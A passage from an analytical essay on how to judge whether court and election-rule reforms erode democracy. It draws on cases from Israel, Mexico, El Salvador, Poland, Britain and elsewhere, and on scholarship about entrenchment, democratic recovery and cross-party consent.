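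Tushnet, in *Review of Dixon and Landau's Abusive Constitutional Borrowing*, accepts intent to weaken democracy's core as the right criterion and calls it a major advance. But he objects that Dixon and Landau apply it to cases where reasonable people disagree about what democracy needs. He asks readers to imagine a party, of the left or the right, that wins a large victory by promising ambitious reforms. The next election may come before voters see any results, and judges chosen by the defeated parties may block the reforms. The government could in good faith try to bypass or replace those judges.

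Tushnet adds that democracies want judges to be accountable as well as independent, which is why politicians almost everywhere help to choose them. After a large shift in public opinion, a court may reflect a majority that no longer exists. In October 2015, Poland's outgoing government filled five seats on the Constitutional Tribunal just before an election it lost. Two of the seats would not become vacant until December, after the new government had taken office, and the Tribunal held those two appointments invalid. The new government refused to accept any of the five. Tushnet can imagine an argument that the two improper appointments tainted the rest, though he doesn't know whether Polish law supports it. He worries that Dixon and Landau rely on local experts who oppose the governments in question.

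He suggests looking instead at what else the government is doing. In a version he admits is crude, a president who takes over the courts and jails opponents is a would-be authoritarian, but one who takes over the courts without jailing anyone may not be.

Dixon and Landau reply that abuse is a matter of degree and that observers can still distinguish persuading voters from rigging the rules so that a party wins whatever voters think. They say they consulted both a strong critic of the Polish reforms and a scholar with a more qualified view. They concede that some cases are borderline. Thailand's Constitutional Court banned the parties of Thaksin Shinawatra, a popular prime minister, and helped create the vacuum in which the army seized power, but some judges may have sincerely believed Thaksin threatened democracy.

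Tushnet is right that intent is hard to prove and that good-faith reformers sometimes need to change courts, but his alternative has two serious drawbacks. A warning that comes only once a government is jailing its opponents is too late to be much use. And if observers judge a court reform by the merits of the government's other policies, supporters and opponents of that government will reach opposite conclusions about the reform.

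Looking at effects avoids some of this difficulty. Petrov (2024), in *How to Detect Abusive Constitutional Practices*, proposes asking how far a change would foreseeably reduce the accountability of those in power. He generally considers the loss substantial if it lets them unilaterally endanger the work of the bodies that hold them to account. He measures the loss from the country's own starting point, so a large drop in a strong democracy counts even if the country remains well above Dixon and Landau's minimum.

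### Why weaker courts can be compatible with democracy

Some courts serve the government instead of checking it. In 2017 Cambodia's highest court banned the only serious opposition party, and the ruling party then won every seat in parliament. After the opposition won control of Venezuela's legislature in 2015, the Supreme Court helped the president strip the legislature of power. Reforms that took away the powers these courts used would probably have made elections in either country more meaningful.

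Independent judges can also go too far. Hungary's Constitutional Court struck down nearly a third of the laws it reviewed in its early years, and many people still believe this stunted the country's democracy. In 2015, India's Supreme Court struck down a constitutional amendment that would have reduced judges' control over judicial appointments. The amendment had considerable support across parties, and although the judges had a serious argument about independence, they were also protecting their own power.

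Stable democracies also disagree about how much power judges should have over legislation. The Dutch constitution forbids courts to review whether acts of parliament are constitutional. British judges can declare that an act violates human rights, but the act remains in force unless Parliament changes it. Canadian legislatures can override some constitutional rights for renewable periods of five years. In Germany, as Petrov points out, the justice ministry largely administers the courts, an arrangement that would alarm many Europeans if a new government introduced it elsewhere. A court's power is therefore a poor measure of democracy, and asking four questions about a change is more useful.

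- **Could the body still rule against this government?** A court can keep its formal powers and yet lose the money, the quorum or the independence to use them. In Poland, changes to the Constitutional Tribunal's procedures temporarily paralyzed it, so new laws escaped review. Recent rulings against the government on matters it cares about are good evidence that a court still works.
- **Who chooses its members?** Politicians can share in the choice without controlling the result. The danger is greatest when one party can fill every seat. Venezuela's electoral council was supposed to be nonpartisan, but by 2005 supporters of President Hugo Chávez held a majority on it.
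- **Does the change apply to sitting judges?** A new rule for future vacancies shifts a court slowly and helps whoever wins later elections. A rule that removes the present judges gives their seats to the present government.
- **Does another check take over the work?** A strong second chamber, a federal system or an independent electoral commission may make up for a weaker court, but only if the same party does not control it.

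Removing sitting judges lets a government fill more seats than it normally would. Suppose a court has nine judges with staggered 12-year terms. A government that serves four years will normally fill three seats, but if it ends all the terms at once, it can fill nine. If the replacements also receive full 12-year terms, a new government elected four years later may wait eight years for its first vacancy. Lowering the retirement age can have a similar effect, even if the law never mentions dismissal.

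These questions also explain why weakening an unelected body can be democratic. The Parliament Act 1911, for example, curbed the House of Lords but left the elected Commons in place, and voters could still replace it.

### Harmless rules in a harmful combination

Governments often defend a disputed rule by pointing out that a respected democracy has the same one. This defense may be true of every rule in a system and still mislead. Scheppele coined the word "Frankenstate" for such a system, and in *The rule of law and the Frankenstate* (2013) she described it as made of "perfectly reasonable pieces" that become monstrous in combination.

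Scheppele, in *Worst Practices and the Transnational Legal Order*, gives an example from election law. Germany allowed the populations of its electoral districts to differ from the average by up to 25 percent, although the Venice Commission, a European advisory body on constitutional law, recommends no more than 10 percent. If the average district has 100,000 voters, the smallest may have 75,000 and the largest 125,000. A vote in the smallest then carries about two-thirds more weight than a vote in the largest. The unequal districts did limited damage in Germany because half the members of parliament come from party lists, which bring each party's total seats back into proportion with its votes.

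Hungary redrew its districts after 2010 with the same 25 percent variation as Germany. But it added an Italian-style rule that compensates the winners, so parties that did well in the districts also gained in the party-list count. Scheppele calls the result one of the most disproportionate systems in Europe. Hungary's government could cite Germany for the first rule and Italy for the second, so a critic who compared the rules one at a time would have missed that the second removed the protection that made the first tolerable.

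Despite the combination, Prime Minister Viktor Orbán lost by a wide margin in 2026 after 16 years in office. *Orbán's Ouster*, a discussion at Harvard's Ash Center featuring Scheppele, recounts the defeat. A system that rewards the largest party can hurt the party that created it once another party becomes larger. Until then, it gives that party a bigger majority than its votes justify and makes a narrow defeat less likely.

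In *On New Autocrats, Imitation and Flattery*, Scheppele (2021) also distrusts fixed checklists, including the minimum core. She warns that autocrats read the standards and adjust their conduct, so a precise list shows them how to keep up appearances. They can also leave the damage to others, as when friendly businessmen buy up the independent press without the government passing any law. She would rather directly measure what matters, such as whether people can change their government when they want to.

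Dixon and Landau agree that a list alone is inadequate and that each case needs close study, but they keep their narrow definition because a broader one would blur what counts as abuse. Scheppele's warning also applies to the four questions. For instance, a government could leave sitting judges in place but double the size of the court. The questions work better as a guide to what to investigate than as a test for a government to pass.

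### Israel's reasonableness law

For decades, Israeli judges could strike down a government decision as extremely unreasonable even if the official had the legal power to make it. In January 2023 the Supreme Court relied partly on this doctrine when it ruled that Aryeh Deri, a party leader recently convicted of tax offenses, could not serve as a minister. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu's coalition had already announced a broad plan to curb the courts. In July it enacted one part, which barred all courts from considering whether decisions by the government, the prime minister or other ministers, including decisions about appointments, were reasonable. The vote was 64 to 0 because the opposition boycotted it.

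The best argument for the law is that "unreasonable" has no fixed meaning, so judges can use it to replace an elected minister's judgment with their own. Voters can remove the minister but not the judges. Under the law, courts could still have overturned ministers' decisions on other grounds, such as illegality, discrimination or conflict of interest, and could still have reviewed the reasonableness of decisions by civil servants.

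Opponents pointed to Israel's lack of other checks on the government. The country has a single legislative chamber, which the government usually controls, no federal system, and a partly unwritten constitution that is very easy to amend. Without review for reasonableness, a minister could more easily dismiss an attorney general or another official who obstructed the government. Netanyahu was also on trial for corruption, which gave him a personal interest in who ran the prosecution service. The coalition's wider plan would have let the Knesset, Israel's parliament, override court rulings and given the government more say over judicial appointments. Petrov argues that Israel's constitutional setting and the combination of these proposals made the override potentially much more harmful.

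Scholars had disagreed about Netanyahu's intentions before. Dixon and Landau classified an earlier override proposal as attempted abuse, mainly because its most obvious aim was to protect a bill giving him immunity from prosecution. Tamir thought they might be overstating the danger.

On January 1, 2024, the Supreme Court struck down the reasonableness law by 8 to 7. Twelve of the 15 judges held that in extreme cases the Court could review even Basic Laws, which serve as Israel's constitution. Supporters of the law objected that the judges were ruling on the limits of their own power. They also noted that two judges in the majority had already retired, although Israeli law gave retired judges three months to finish pending cases.

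Considered alone, the law is moderate evidence of erosion. It left the same judges in office, did not change how they were chosen and let them rule against the government on other grounds. Its main problem was that no other institution was ready to take over the review it removed. The plan as a whole is stronger evidence, though the parts that were never enacted should count for less. In March 2025 the Knesset changed the committee that selects judges, increasing politicians' influence. That law is less suspect because it gave the opposition a share of that influence and was to take effect only with the next Knesset.

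### Mexico's elected judges

Mexico amended its constitution in September 2024 to have voters elect all judges, from local courts to the Supreme Court. President Andrés Manuel López Obrador had promoted the change after the Court blocked several of his projects, including a law that weakened the electoral authority. The amendment cut the Supreme Court from eleven members to nine and created an elected tribunal to discipline judges. About half the federal judges, including the whole Supreme Court, faced replacement in 2025, and the rest in a second election.

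Supporters of electing Mexico's judges had a real grievance. Many Mexicans regarded the courts as corrupt, and judges' relatives often held jobs in them. López Obrador's party, Morena, had campaigned on the reform and won the presidency in June 2024 with about 60 percent of the vote. Supporters argued that if voters can choose a president, they should be able to choose judges too. Many American states elect judges, and Bolivia elects the members of its highest courts.

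Mexico's judicial elections differ from American ones in important ways. American states that elect judges generally do so as terms expire, and unelected federal judges can review much of what the states do. Mexico ended its sitting judges' terms early, while one coalition controlled the presidency, both chambers of Congress and most state legislatures. That coalition had won nearly three-quarters of the seats in the lower house with about 54 percent of the vote. Each of the three branches of government had a committee to screen candidates, so Morena, the coalition's main party, dominated two of the three committees.

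Judges had little chance to stop the reform. In October 2024 Congress barred courts from reviewing the content of constitutional amendments. A Supreme Court challenge failed in November because it needed eight votes and only seven of the eleven justices supported it. Most of the justices had already announced that they would leave rather than run for election.

Only about 13 percent of voters took part in the election on June 1, 2025. They faced long ballots full of unfamiliar names, and in many places people handed out sheets showing which candidates to choose. All nine winners of Supreme Court seats appeared on such sheets. Three of the winners were sitting justices appointed by López Obrador. Observers from the Organization of American States advised other countries in the region not to copy the model.

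Mexico's reform is strong evidence that a check on the government has been weakened, chiefly because it replaced sitting judges when no other national institution was independent of the governing coalition. With so few voters, an organized party can easily decide the result, and the disciplinary tribunal gives judges another reason to be cautious. Popular election is a legitimate way to make courts accountable, and low turnout does not prove that the new judges will obey the government. But Mexico could have tackled nepotism and introduced elections gradually, as seats became vacant. A series of rulings against the government on matters it cares about would be a good reason to revise this conclusion.

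### El Salvador's new judges and the end of term limits

In El Salvador, President Nayib Bukele's party and its allies held more than two-thirds of the seats in the new Legislative Assembly that first met on May 1, 2021. That day, the assembly dismissed the attorney general and all five judges of the Constitutional Chamber, the part of the Supreme Court that interprets the constitution, and installed replacements within hours. That August, it passed a law forcing judges to retire at 60 or after 30 years of service, which affected about a third of the country's judges.

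In September 2021, El Salvador's new Constitutional Chamber ruled that a president could run for a second consecutive term, although lawyers had long understood the constitution to forbid it. Bukele ran in February 2024 and won about 85 percent of the vote. On July 31, 2025, the Assembly voted 57 to 3 to abolish presidential term limits. It also lengthened terms from five years to six, ended presidential runoffs and moved the next election from 2029 to 2027.

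Bukele's supporters can point out that the constitution lets a two-thirds majority of the Assembly dismiss Supreme Court judges. They accused the judges of endangering lives by blocking emergency measures during the pandemic. They can also cite El Salvador's murder rate, which was once one of the highest in the world and by the official count fell below 2 per 100,000 people in 2024. Few elected leaders are as popular as Bukele. He has defended unlimited re-election by saying that most developed countries allow it for their heads of government.

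The constitution, however, allows dismissal only for causes already specified in law, and the Assembly removed the whole chamber in one evening without a serious hearing. Bukele's comparison with developed countries has the flaw that Scheppele describes. Most of those countries have prime ministers, whom parliament can dismiss, rather than presidents with fixed terms. His popularity shows that voters wanted him in 2024, but not that they could remove him if they changed their minds while his allies controlled the Assembly and the courts.

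The answers to all four questions point to erosion here. The judges who had ruled against the government lost their seats, the president's allies chose their successors, the change took effect at once, and the Assembly could not serve as a substitute check. The order of events also matters. Permission for a second term would have been unremarkable by Dixon and Landau's comparison with other democracies. But in El Salvador it came from judges whom the president's allies had installed four months earlier, and it kept Bukele in office to sign the end of term limits in 2025.

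## Can the next government undo the change?

El Salvador's next assembly could restore presidential term limits in one sitting if 45 of its 60 members agreed. Since January 2025, a single legislature has been able to amend the constitution with that majority, which is how Bukele's party abolished the limits so quickly. But only three members voted against abolition. Their side would have to win 42 more seats while Bukele's allies control the courts, so the change may last for decades despite the simple procedure for reversing it.

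A change is legally reversible if an ordinary majority can repeal it. It is practically reversible if the side that lost can still win a majority and use it. Its effects are reversible if repeal would repair the harm. A change can be reversible in one of these senses and not in the others. In Zimbabwe, the parliament elected in 2030 could return to five-year terms, but that would not give Zimbabweans back the election they would have had in 2028. The American two-term limit is very hard to repeal, since that would take two-thirds of each house of Congress and three-quarters of the states, but it has never stopped the losing party from winning the next presidential election. It probably helps that party by removing popular incumbents.

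Legal reversibility is also a matter of degree. *Constitutional Handcuffs* (Albert 2017) describes a range from ordinary laws to clauses that nobody may ever amend. *Entrenchment, Incrementalism, and Constitutional Collapse* (Gilbert) shows that a high voting threshold also keeps successful changes small. Suppose a tax rate is 1 percent and three legislators would prefer 2, 10 and 20 percent. By majority vote they can raise it to 10, because two of them prefer 10 to 1. If all three must agree, they can go little further than 2. So if a government makes a large change by simple majority and then raises the threshold for altering it, its successors may be able to make only small changes to it.

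### May one majority bind the next?

The usual argument for treating irreversible changes as suspect is that no majority has the right to bind a later one. Michael Klarman, an American legal historian, developed it in *Majoritarian Judicial Review* (1997). He distinguishes two kinds of entrenchment. In the first, officials rig elections or restrict political speech to hold off challengers. In the second, which he calls cross-temporal entrenchment, today's majority tries to control what later majorities can decide. He condemns this second kind as "inconsistent with the democratic principle that present majorities rule themselves". He accepts that every law affects the future to some extent, but objects when a majority seeks more control over the future than it needs to govern the present.

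Posner and Vermeule (2002), in *Legislative Entrenchment*, quote Klarman and reject his conclusion. They argue that legislatures should be free to bind their successors, within other constitutional limits. Their example is a statute that bans bicycles from a park and requires a two-thirds majority to repeal either the ban or the requirement itself. If the requirement didn't also cover itself, a bare majority could repeal it first and then the ban.

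A law that later legislatures can't easily repeal can be useful. Lenders may charge a government less interest if its successors would need a supermajority to repudiate the debt. Posner and Vermeule also point out that nobody objects when a legislature sets a law to expire on a fixed date, although this too decides something in advance for later legislators. And legislatures burden their successors all the time by other means. If this year's majority replaces a park's smooth paths with gravel, a later majority that wants bicycles there must pay to repave them. Posner and Vermeule see no substantive difference between using gravel to make a policy harder to adopt and using a voting rule to do so.

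One difference is that any majority willing to pay can remove the gravel, while a two-thirds rule lets a minority that prefers the status quo block change, and that minority is often the party that wrote the rule. Still, the essay makes a blanket ban on binding future governments hard to defend.

It does much less to defend self-entrenchment. Posner and Vermeule set aside the protection of officials against challengers at the outset, and they note that the American constitution's fixed election dates would stop members of Congress from extending their own terms. British members of Parliament faced no such obstacle. An act of 1694 had limited each Parliament to three years, but in 1716 the sitting Parliament extended the limit to seven years and applied the change to itself. Voters would have kept their election if the three-year limit had been harder to repeal, but no Parliament could bind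 the next.

A formal barrier also lasts only as long as people choose to respect it. Posner and Vermeule's classic example of entrenchment is a pair of United States Senate rules. One requires 60 votes to end debate, and the other keeps the Senate's rules in force until senators change them by the procedure the rules lay down. In 2013 a Democratic majority got around both with a simple-majority vote to reinterpret the 60-vote rule for most nominations. Republicans did the same for Supreme Court nominations in 2017.

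### Whom does permanence protect?

Permanence alone does not make a change suspect, or the marker would also apply to bills of rights and the abolition of slavery. The Thirteenth Amendment, which abolished slavery in the United States in 1865, is as hard to repeal as the two-term limit. But the original constitution had also protected the slave trade, by forbidding any amendment before 1808 that would let Congress ban the import of slaves. Both provisions bound later majorities, though only the abolition of slavery was just, so the difficulty of repealing a provision does not show whether it is just.

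In *Democratic Revisability and the Legitimacy of Constitutional Entrenchments*, Hohnerlein (2024) argues that whether a rule should be hard to change depends on its content. He disagrees with theorists who think a constitution may make anything permanent if enough people agreed to it at the start. He says this undervalues ordinary legislation, which also has democratic authority, and that supermajority rules let a minority block change. He would reserve special protection for rules that help make majority decisions acceptable to everyone, such as fair democratic procedures and rights that secure respect for individuals. Protecting cultural traditions and economic policies in this way is harder to justify.

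This suggests a narrower version of the marker. Permanence is suspect when it protects officeholders from replacement, but much less so when it protects citizens' ability to replace them. Secure voting rights and fixed election dates protect that ability. So does the ban on slavery, since people whom the law treats as property cannot vote, though that is not the main reason for the ban. Like Roosevelt's pension program, a constitutional balanced-budget rule is weak evidence of erosion because voters can still dismiss the government.

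Governments will try to exploit this distinction, because almost any body that a party has filled with its allies can be presented as a guardian of rights. It therefore helps to compare the majority that made a change with the majority needed to undo it. A party that passes a rule with 51 percent of the votes but requires 67 percent for repeal denies its successors the power it used. The comparison can mislead when an electoral system turns about half of the vote into two-thirds of the seats, as with Hungary's two-thirds laws. An observer should also check whether the change keeps particular people in their posts.

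### Britain's fixed-term parliaments

Until 2011, a British prime minister could in practice call an election at any time within five years of the last one, and preferred to do so when the polls looked good. In 2010 the Conservatives formed a coalition with the much smaller Liberal Democrats, who feared that Prime Minister David Cameron would call an early election as soon as it suited his party. The Fixed-term Parliaments Act 2011 set elections five years apart. An earlier election required the votes of two-thirds of all members of the House of Commons, or a vote of no confidence followed by 14 days in which no government won the House's confidence.

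The Act suited the coalition that passed it because it protected each partner from the other and made a full five-year term likely, whereas many earlier parliaments had lasted about four. The coalition's first proposal was more obviously self-serving. It would have required the votes of 55 percent of members to force an early election. The Conservatives held about 47 percent of the seats, so all the other parties together would have fallen just short. Ministers dropped that figure after heavy criticism. But the Act also took away the prime minister's choice of election date, which is an advantage of holding office.

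The Act was easy to undo. It required two-thirds of members for an early election but only a simple majority for its own repeal, so it lacked the self-protecting clause that Posner and Vermeule describe. In 2017 Theresa May won the two-thirds vote easily. In the autumn of 2019 Boris Johnson, who had no majority, failed three times to reach two-thirds, although more members voted for an election than against each time. His government then introduced a short bill that set an election date in December and needed only a simple majority. The Commons passed it by 438 votes to 20. Both the Conservatives and Labour promised in that election to repeal the 2011 Act, and Parliament did so in March 2022.

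In practice, too, the Act had left the opposition able to compete, and its effects needed little repair. But the repeal gave the choice of election date back to the prime minister and barred courts from reviewing how that power is used. Judged by who benefits, the repeal looks more self-serving than the Act. The advantage is limited, though. Rishi Sunak used the restored power to call an election for July 2024, about six months before he had to, and lost heavily.

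### Poland since 2023

The Law and Justice party (PiS), which governed Poland from 2015 to 2023, changed the courts mainly through ordinary statutes because it never had enough seats to amend the constitution. Its opponents still won the October 2023 election, but three years later Prime Minister Donald Tusk's coalition has not been able to repeal the central changes.

In Poland, the National Council of the Judiciary nominates judges. In 2017 and 2018 the Law and Justice party (PiS) let politicians choose the council's 15 judge members, whom other judges had previously chosen. Poland's Supreme Court held in 2019 that the council was no longer independent, and the European Court of Human Rights reached the same conclusion in 2021. Donald Tusk's coalition passed a bill to let judges choose those members again, but President Karol Nawrocki, whom PiS backs, vetoed it in February 2026. He called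 it clearly unconstitutional and said the government could use it to remove judges it feared. According to Free Malaysia Today's *Poland's president vetoes bill restoring courts' independence* (2026), overriding a veto takes 60 percent of the vote in parliament, more than Tusk's coalition has. Nawrocki's predecessor, Andrzej Duda, another PiS ally, had also blocked court reforms.

PiS did not create the presidential veto, and Nawrocki won a competitive election in 2025. To that extent the deadlock is ordinary divided government, which voters brought about and can end. A government that cannot repeal a law because it lost the presidency differs from one whose predecessor rigged the means of repeal. PiS was lucky to have a friendly president in office when it passed its own changes.

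The Constitutional Tribunal is a better example of entrenchment. Its 15 judges serve nine-year terms, so a new government that follows the rules can expect to wait more than one four-year term to choose a majority. Tusk's coalition lengthened the wait by refusing to recognize the Tribunal and letting vacancies build up. By early 2026, according to Infostart's *Alkotmányos káosz fenyeget Lengyelországban* (2026), only nine judges were left, all elected while PiS was in power.

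Parliament elected six judges in March. President Nawrocki accepted the oaths of only two, enough to give the Tribunal the 11 judges it needs for its most important cases. His office cited "serious doubts" about how parliament had elected the other four, as Anews reported in *Poland heads for constitutional crisis as gov't bypasses president on judge swearing-in* (2026). The government replied that the president's role is ceremonial and that he cannot pick the judges he likes. The four took their oaths in parliament instead, but the Tribunal's president, Bogdan Święczkowski, refused to let them hear cases.

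In September parliament elected a seventh judge, Maciej Berek, who had served in Tusk's cabinet, and Nawrocki refused to accept his oath too. The Venice Commission then advised that the president must urgently accept the oaths of judges elected by parliament. UA.News' *Maciej Berek takes oath in Sejm without Karol Nawrocki* reports that the commission also believes judges may take the oath without the president if he refuses, provided they use the legal form and deliver it to him.

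On October 30, 2026, judges elected by the current parliament announced that they had suspended Święczkowski and his deputy. One of the judges whom Nawrocki had refused, Anna Korwin-Piotrowska, took charge. The suspended leadership called this a coup. Nawrocki turned back from an official trip to Senegal and pushed his way into the building during the night. Former presidents of the Tribunal backed the change, but the Helsinki Foundation for Human Rights in Warsaw thought its legal basis doubtful, as iDNES.cz reported in *Bývalí předsedové polského ústavního soudu podpořili změny ve vedení. Naopak kritizovali Nawrockého* (2026). Marcin Matczak, a lawyer and well-known critic of PiS, said it had no legal basis, according to Mediafax's *Tensiuni majore în Polonia, la Curtea Constituțională* (2026).

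The effects on the ordinary courts are the hardest to reverse. About 3,000 judges appointed through the altered council have been deciding cases for years. A government bill would have settled the status of these judges and their rulings, but Nawrocki vetoed it on November 30. Notes from Poland's *Poland's president vetoes government bill to resolve status of illegitimately appointed judges* (2026) quotes his objection that it would "divide judges into better and worse". Of the judges quoted in Rzeczpospolita's *Będą kary i nie ma złudzeń. Co czeka Polskę po wecie prezydenta* (2026), some expect the veto to bring disaster and large fines, while others think it saved the courts from paralysis.

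Even a government with a friendly president would struggle to deal with the rulings made by improperly appointed judges. Cancelling them all would harm people who had relied on them in a divorce or a property sale, while letting them all stand would leave people who had lost before those judges without a remedy. Reviewing the cases one by one would take years, and the next parliamentary election is due in 2027.

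### How often do countries recover?

Beyond Poland, researchers have tried to count how often democratic decline is reversed. They mostly use data from Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), an institute at the University of Gothenburg whose country experts rate things like the fairness of elections and freedom of speech. In *When Autocratization is Reversed*, a 2024 working paper published as an article in 2025, Nord, Angiolillo and colleagues looked for what the article calls "U-turns", in which a country's score for electoral democracy falls substantially and then rises substantially soon afterwards, partly in reaction to the fall. Zambia qualifies because its opposition organized against President Edgar Lungu's repression and beat him in 2021. Ghana's return to democracy from 1992 does not, because the coup it would have reversed took place more than ten years earlier.

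The share of declines that end in a U-turn depends on which declines one counts.

| Declines counted | Share ending in a U-turn |
|---|---|
| All countries, 1900–2023 | 52 percent |
| Countries that began as democracies, 1900–2023 | 46 percent |
| Countries that began as democracies, 1994–2023 | 42 percent |

The top row comes from Nord's count of 102 U-turns in 198 episodes, and the other two come from V-Dem's January 2025 policy brief. Many recent declines are still under way, so the last figure could change. A U-turn doesn't have to end in democracy, since a harsh dictatorship that becomes milder can count as one.

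Of the 44 U-turns in the working paper that started in democracies, 39 passed through a period of autocracy first. V-Dem found that only about 11 percent of democracies in decline avoided a breakdown, and it counts Poland among them. Recovery seems more likely when it starts early. Successful reversals began on average about five years after the decline did. With the possible exception of Bolivia, V-Dem found no democracy that broke down and then regained its earlier level after a decline of more than ten years. But delay may not be what prevents recovery, because weak autocrats tend to fall early and strong ones tend to last. Hungary, where Orbán lost after 16 years, is now a test of this pattern.

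Recoveries also tend to be short. In *The Myth of Democratic Resilience*, Bianchi, Cheeseman and Cyr (2025) checked whether countries that had gone from democracy to autocracy and back held their new level of democracy for five years. Of the countries that recovered before 1994, about 82 percent did. Only two of the later recoveries lasted that long, those of Mali and Malawi, and both countries ceased to be democracies in the sixth year. The article counts 21 recoveries since 1994 but reports these two as 10.5 percent, which would fit a total of 19. Either way, the share is about one in ten. The five-year test is strict, since a country can fall below its new level and remain a democracy. The figures describe whole countries, so they cannot show whether any particular law was repealed or would have been worth repealing.

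Bianchi and colleagues partly blame officials who stay in their posts after the leader who appointed them has gone. In Sri Lanka, Maithripala Sirisena won the presidency in 2015 on a promise to limit its powers, after ten years of rule by Mahinda Rajapaksa, but Rajapaksa's loyalists still filled many of the institutions Sirisena meant to reform. New leaders may also lose interest in giving up powers they have just acquired. In 2018 Sirisena dismissed his prime minister and tried to replace him with Rajapaksa. In Zambia, President Hakainde Hichilema, whom Lungu's government had once jailed, decriminalized criticism of the president soon after taking office. His government has since made it harder for opposition parties to organize and passed an intrusive cybercrime law.

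## What does support from rival parties show?

In Zambia, the politicians who have to work under the new restrictions on opposition parties have the most reason to study them. Whenever a government changes the rules of political competition, its rivals stand to lose if the new rule is rigged, so they examine it closely. They also know things that a judge or a foreign scholar could easily miss, such as which towns a new district boundary would split or who would really control an electoral commission. If they examine a change and still vote for it, it is probably not rigged against them.

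Rival parties' refusal to support a change is much weaker evidence than their support, since opposition parties also vote against reasonable proposals to please their supporters or to deny the government a success. Suppose a legislature considers 200 rule changes, half of them fair and half self-serving, and the opposition supports 40 of the fair ones and 5 of the self-serving ones. Of the 45 changes the opposition supports, 40 (89 percent) are fair. Of the 155 it does not support, 95 (61 percent) are self-serving, which is only modestly above the 50 percent an observer would assume without knowing how the opposition voted.

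Suppose politics becomes so bitter that the opposition supports only 10 of the fair changes and 1 of the self-serving ones. Its support is still good evidence of fairness, since 10 of the 11 changes it supports, or 91 percent, are fair. But only 99 of the 189 changes it rejects, or 52 percent, are self-serving, so its refusal is now almost no evidence that a change is self-serving.

### Constitutions that several parties had to approve

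The best statistical evidence on rivals' consent concerns whole constitutions. Negretto and Sánchez-Talanquer (2021), in *Constitutional Origins and Liberal Democracy*, argue that a new constitution is more likely to strengthen liberal democracy when parties with different supporters have to agree on it. Parties that cannot pass a constitution alone will insist on protection for whoever ends up in opposition. Each party also has a reason to object if the government later breaks the agreement.

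The study covers constitutions adopted around the world between 1900 and 2015, except those that operated mostly under dictatorship. It classes a constitution as plural if at least two independent parties or groups had to cooperate to pass it, taking into account who actually held the votes as well as the formal majority required. Spain's 1978 constitution and South Africa's 1996 constitution qualify, but Venezuela's of 1999 and Hungary's of 2011 do not, because one political camp controlled the drafting.

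They then compared scores on V-Dem's liberal democracy index from the ten years before drafting began with scores from the ten years after adoption. The index runs from 0 to 1 and covers civil liberties, the rule of law and checks on the executive. The averages below come from the article's online appendix.

| Who had to approve the constitution | Number | Score before | Score after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
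| At least two parties or groups | 71 | 0.234 | 0.503 | 0.269 |
| One party or leader | 57 | 0.208 | 0.319 | 0.111 |

Scores rose in both groups, partly because many of these constitutions accompanied a move from dictatorship to democracy, but they rose by 0.158 more where rivals had to agree. Comparing gains in this way, a method called difference-in-differences, removes the influence of anything that affects both groups equally and of lasting features of a country, such as its geography. The extra gain falls to 0.065 in a model that also adjusts for national income, party competition, the strength of civil society and other things that change over time. Approval by three or more parties did no better than approval by two. Referendums and public consultations made no measurable difference, which is a reason not to treat a popular vote like Rwanda's as a substitute for the consent of rivals.

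The benefit also fades. In an earlier draft, Negretto and Sánchez Talanquer (2018) estimated it year by year and could distinguish it from zero only for the first six years, or the first four after controlling for national income. They think the bargain holds while the parties that made it remain evenly matched, and that if one comes to dominate, the others can no longer enforce it.

Countries whose parties cooperate may differ from the rest to begin with. Those in the study were richer and already slightly more liberal, and cooperation was much more common in the 1990s than in the 1960s or 1970s. Comparing gains instead of levels accounts for differences that stay constant, but not for other factors that would have produced gains in the cooperative countries anyway, and no test can fully rule those out. The most obvious such factor is the balance of power between parties. Parties write a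 constitution together because none of them can dominate, and the same balance might restrain a government even under a constitution that it had written alone.

This problem matters more to people drafting a constitution than to an observer looking for signs of erosion. Drafters need to know whether cooperation causes the improvement, while the observer only needs to know that the two tend to occur together. But the observer usually has to judge one change to one rule, and an average across 128 constitutions is a rough guide to a single case.

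### When rivals agree at the voters' expense

Parties can also agree because a change suits them both. After the 2000 census, California's Democrats controlled the legislature and could have drawn districts that took seats from the Republicans. The Los Angeles Times (2002) reported that they chose instead to protect all 32 of their members of Congress and leave the Republicans with their 20, and the Republicans agreed. The districts for the state legislature followed the same pattern. According to an opinion article in the Los Angeles Times (2005), more than two-thirds of each house voted for the plan, and none of the 153 seats up for election in November 2004 changed party. PPIC, a California research institute, counted seven changes of party in 612 races over four elections.

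This reform easily met the ordinary standard of cross-party support, but it left voters with little chance of replacing the party that represented them. In *Gerrymandering and Political Cartels* (2002), Samuel Issacharoff, who had helped to develop the comparison between politics and markets, likened such deals to agreements between firms to stay out of each other's territory. The legal scholar Kang notes that Issacharoff argued that the Supreme Court should strike down any map that elected officials draw. In *Gaffney v. Cummings* (1973), however, the Court had upheld a map on which both parties had agreed to protect their incumbents. According to *The law of gerrymandering*, it did so because the map was meant to reflect the parties' relative strength.

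Persily (2002), in *In Defense of Foxes Guarding Henhouses*, replied that such maps do not entrench legislators. State legislatures had high turnover and often changed hands between the parties. Members of the House of Representatives also won reelection at about the same rate as senators, whom redistricting cannot protect because they run statewide. This is a good reason to doubt that maps explain most of the security that American incumbents enjoy. The evidence is less reassuring about California, where new members kept arriving but the seats stayed with the same parties. In ballot measures in 2008 and 2010, California voters took the job of drawing districts away from legislators and gave it to an independent citizens' commission.

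A bargain between rival parties helped to end democracy in Nicaragua. In 2000 the governing Liberals and Daniel Ortega's Sandinistas agreed to lower the share of the vote needed to win the presidency without a runoff from 45 percent to 40, or to 35 for a candidate with a five-point lead. The Liberal president, Arnoldo Alemán, got a guaranteed seat in the legislature, which gave him immunity from prosecution. Ortega won in 2006 with 38 percent, and the Supreme Court later removed the limit on his terms. Riedl, McCoy and colleagues (2025), in *Pathways of Democratic Backsliding, Resistance, and (Partial) Recoveries*, treat Nicaragua as a case of "elite collusion", in which politicians from different parties share out offices and shield one another from the public. They add that power-sharing can also be healthy, since coalition partners may restrain a president. The Liberals were a serious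 party and the change hurt them badly, but their leaders had not expected it to, and Alemán stood to gain personally.

### Agreement that left out black Americans

A rival party may reject a fair reform because it expects to lose votes. In 1869 the House of Representatives approved the Fifteenth Amendment, which forbids states to deny anyone the vote because of race, with no Democratic votes. Democrats expected black southerners to vote Republican, so they had an interest in opposing it. An observer who insisted on rivals' support would have counted their opposition against one of the most democratic changes in the country's history. The parties later cooperated for a long period at the expense of the black Americans the amendment had protected.

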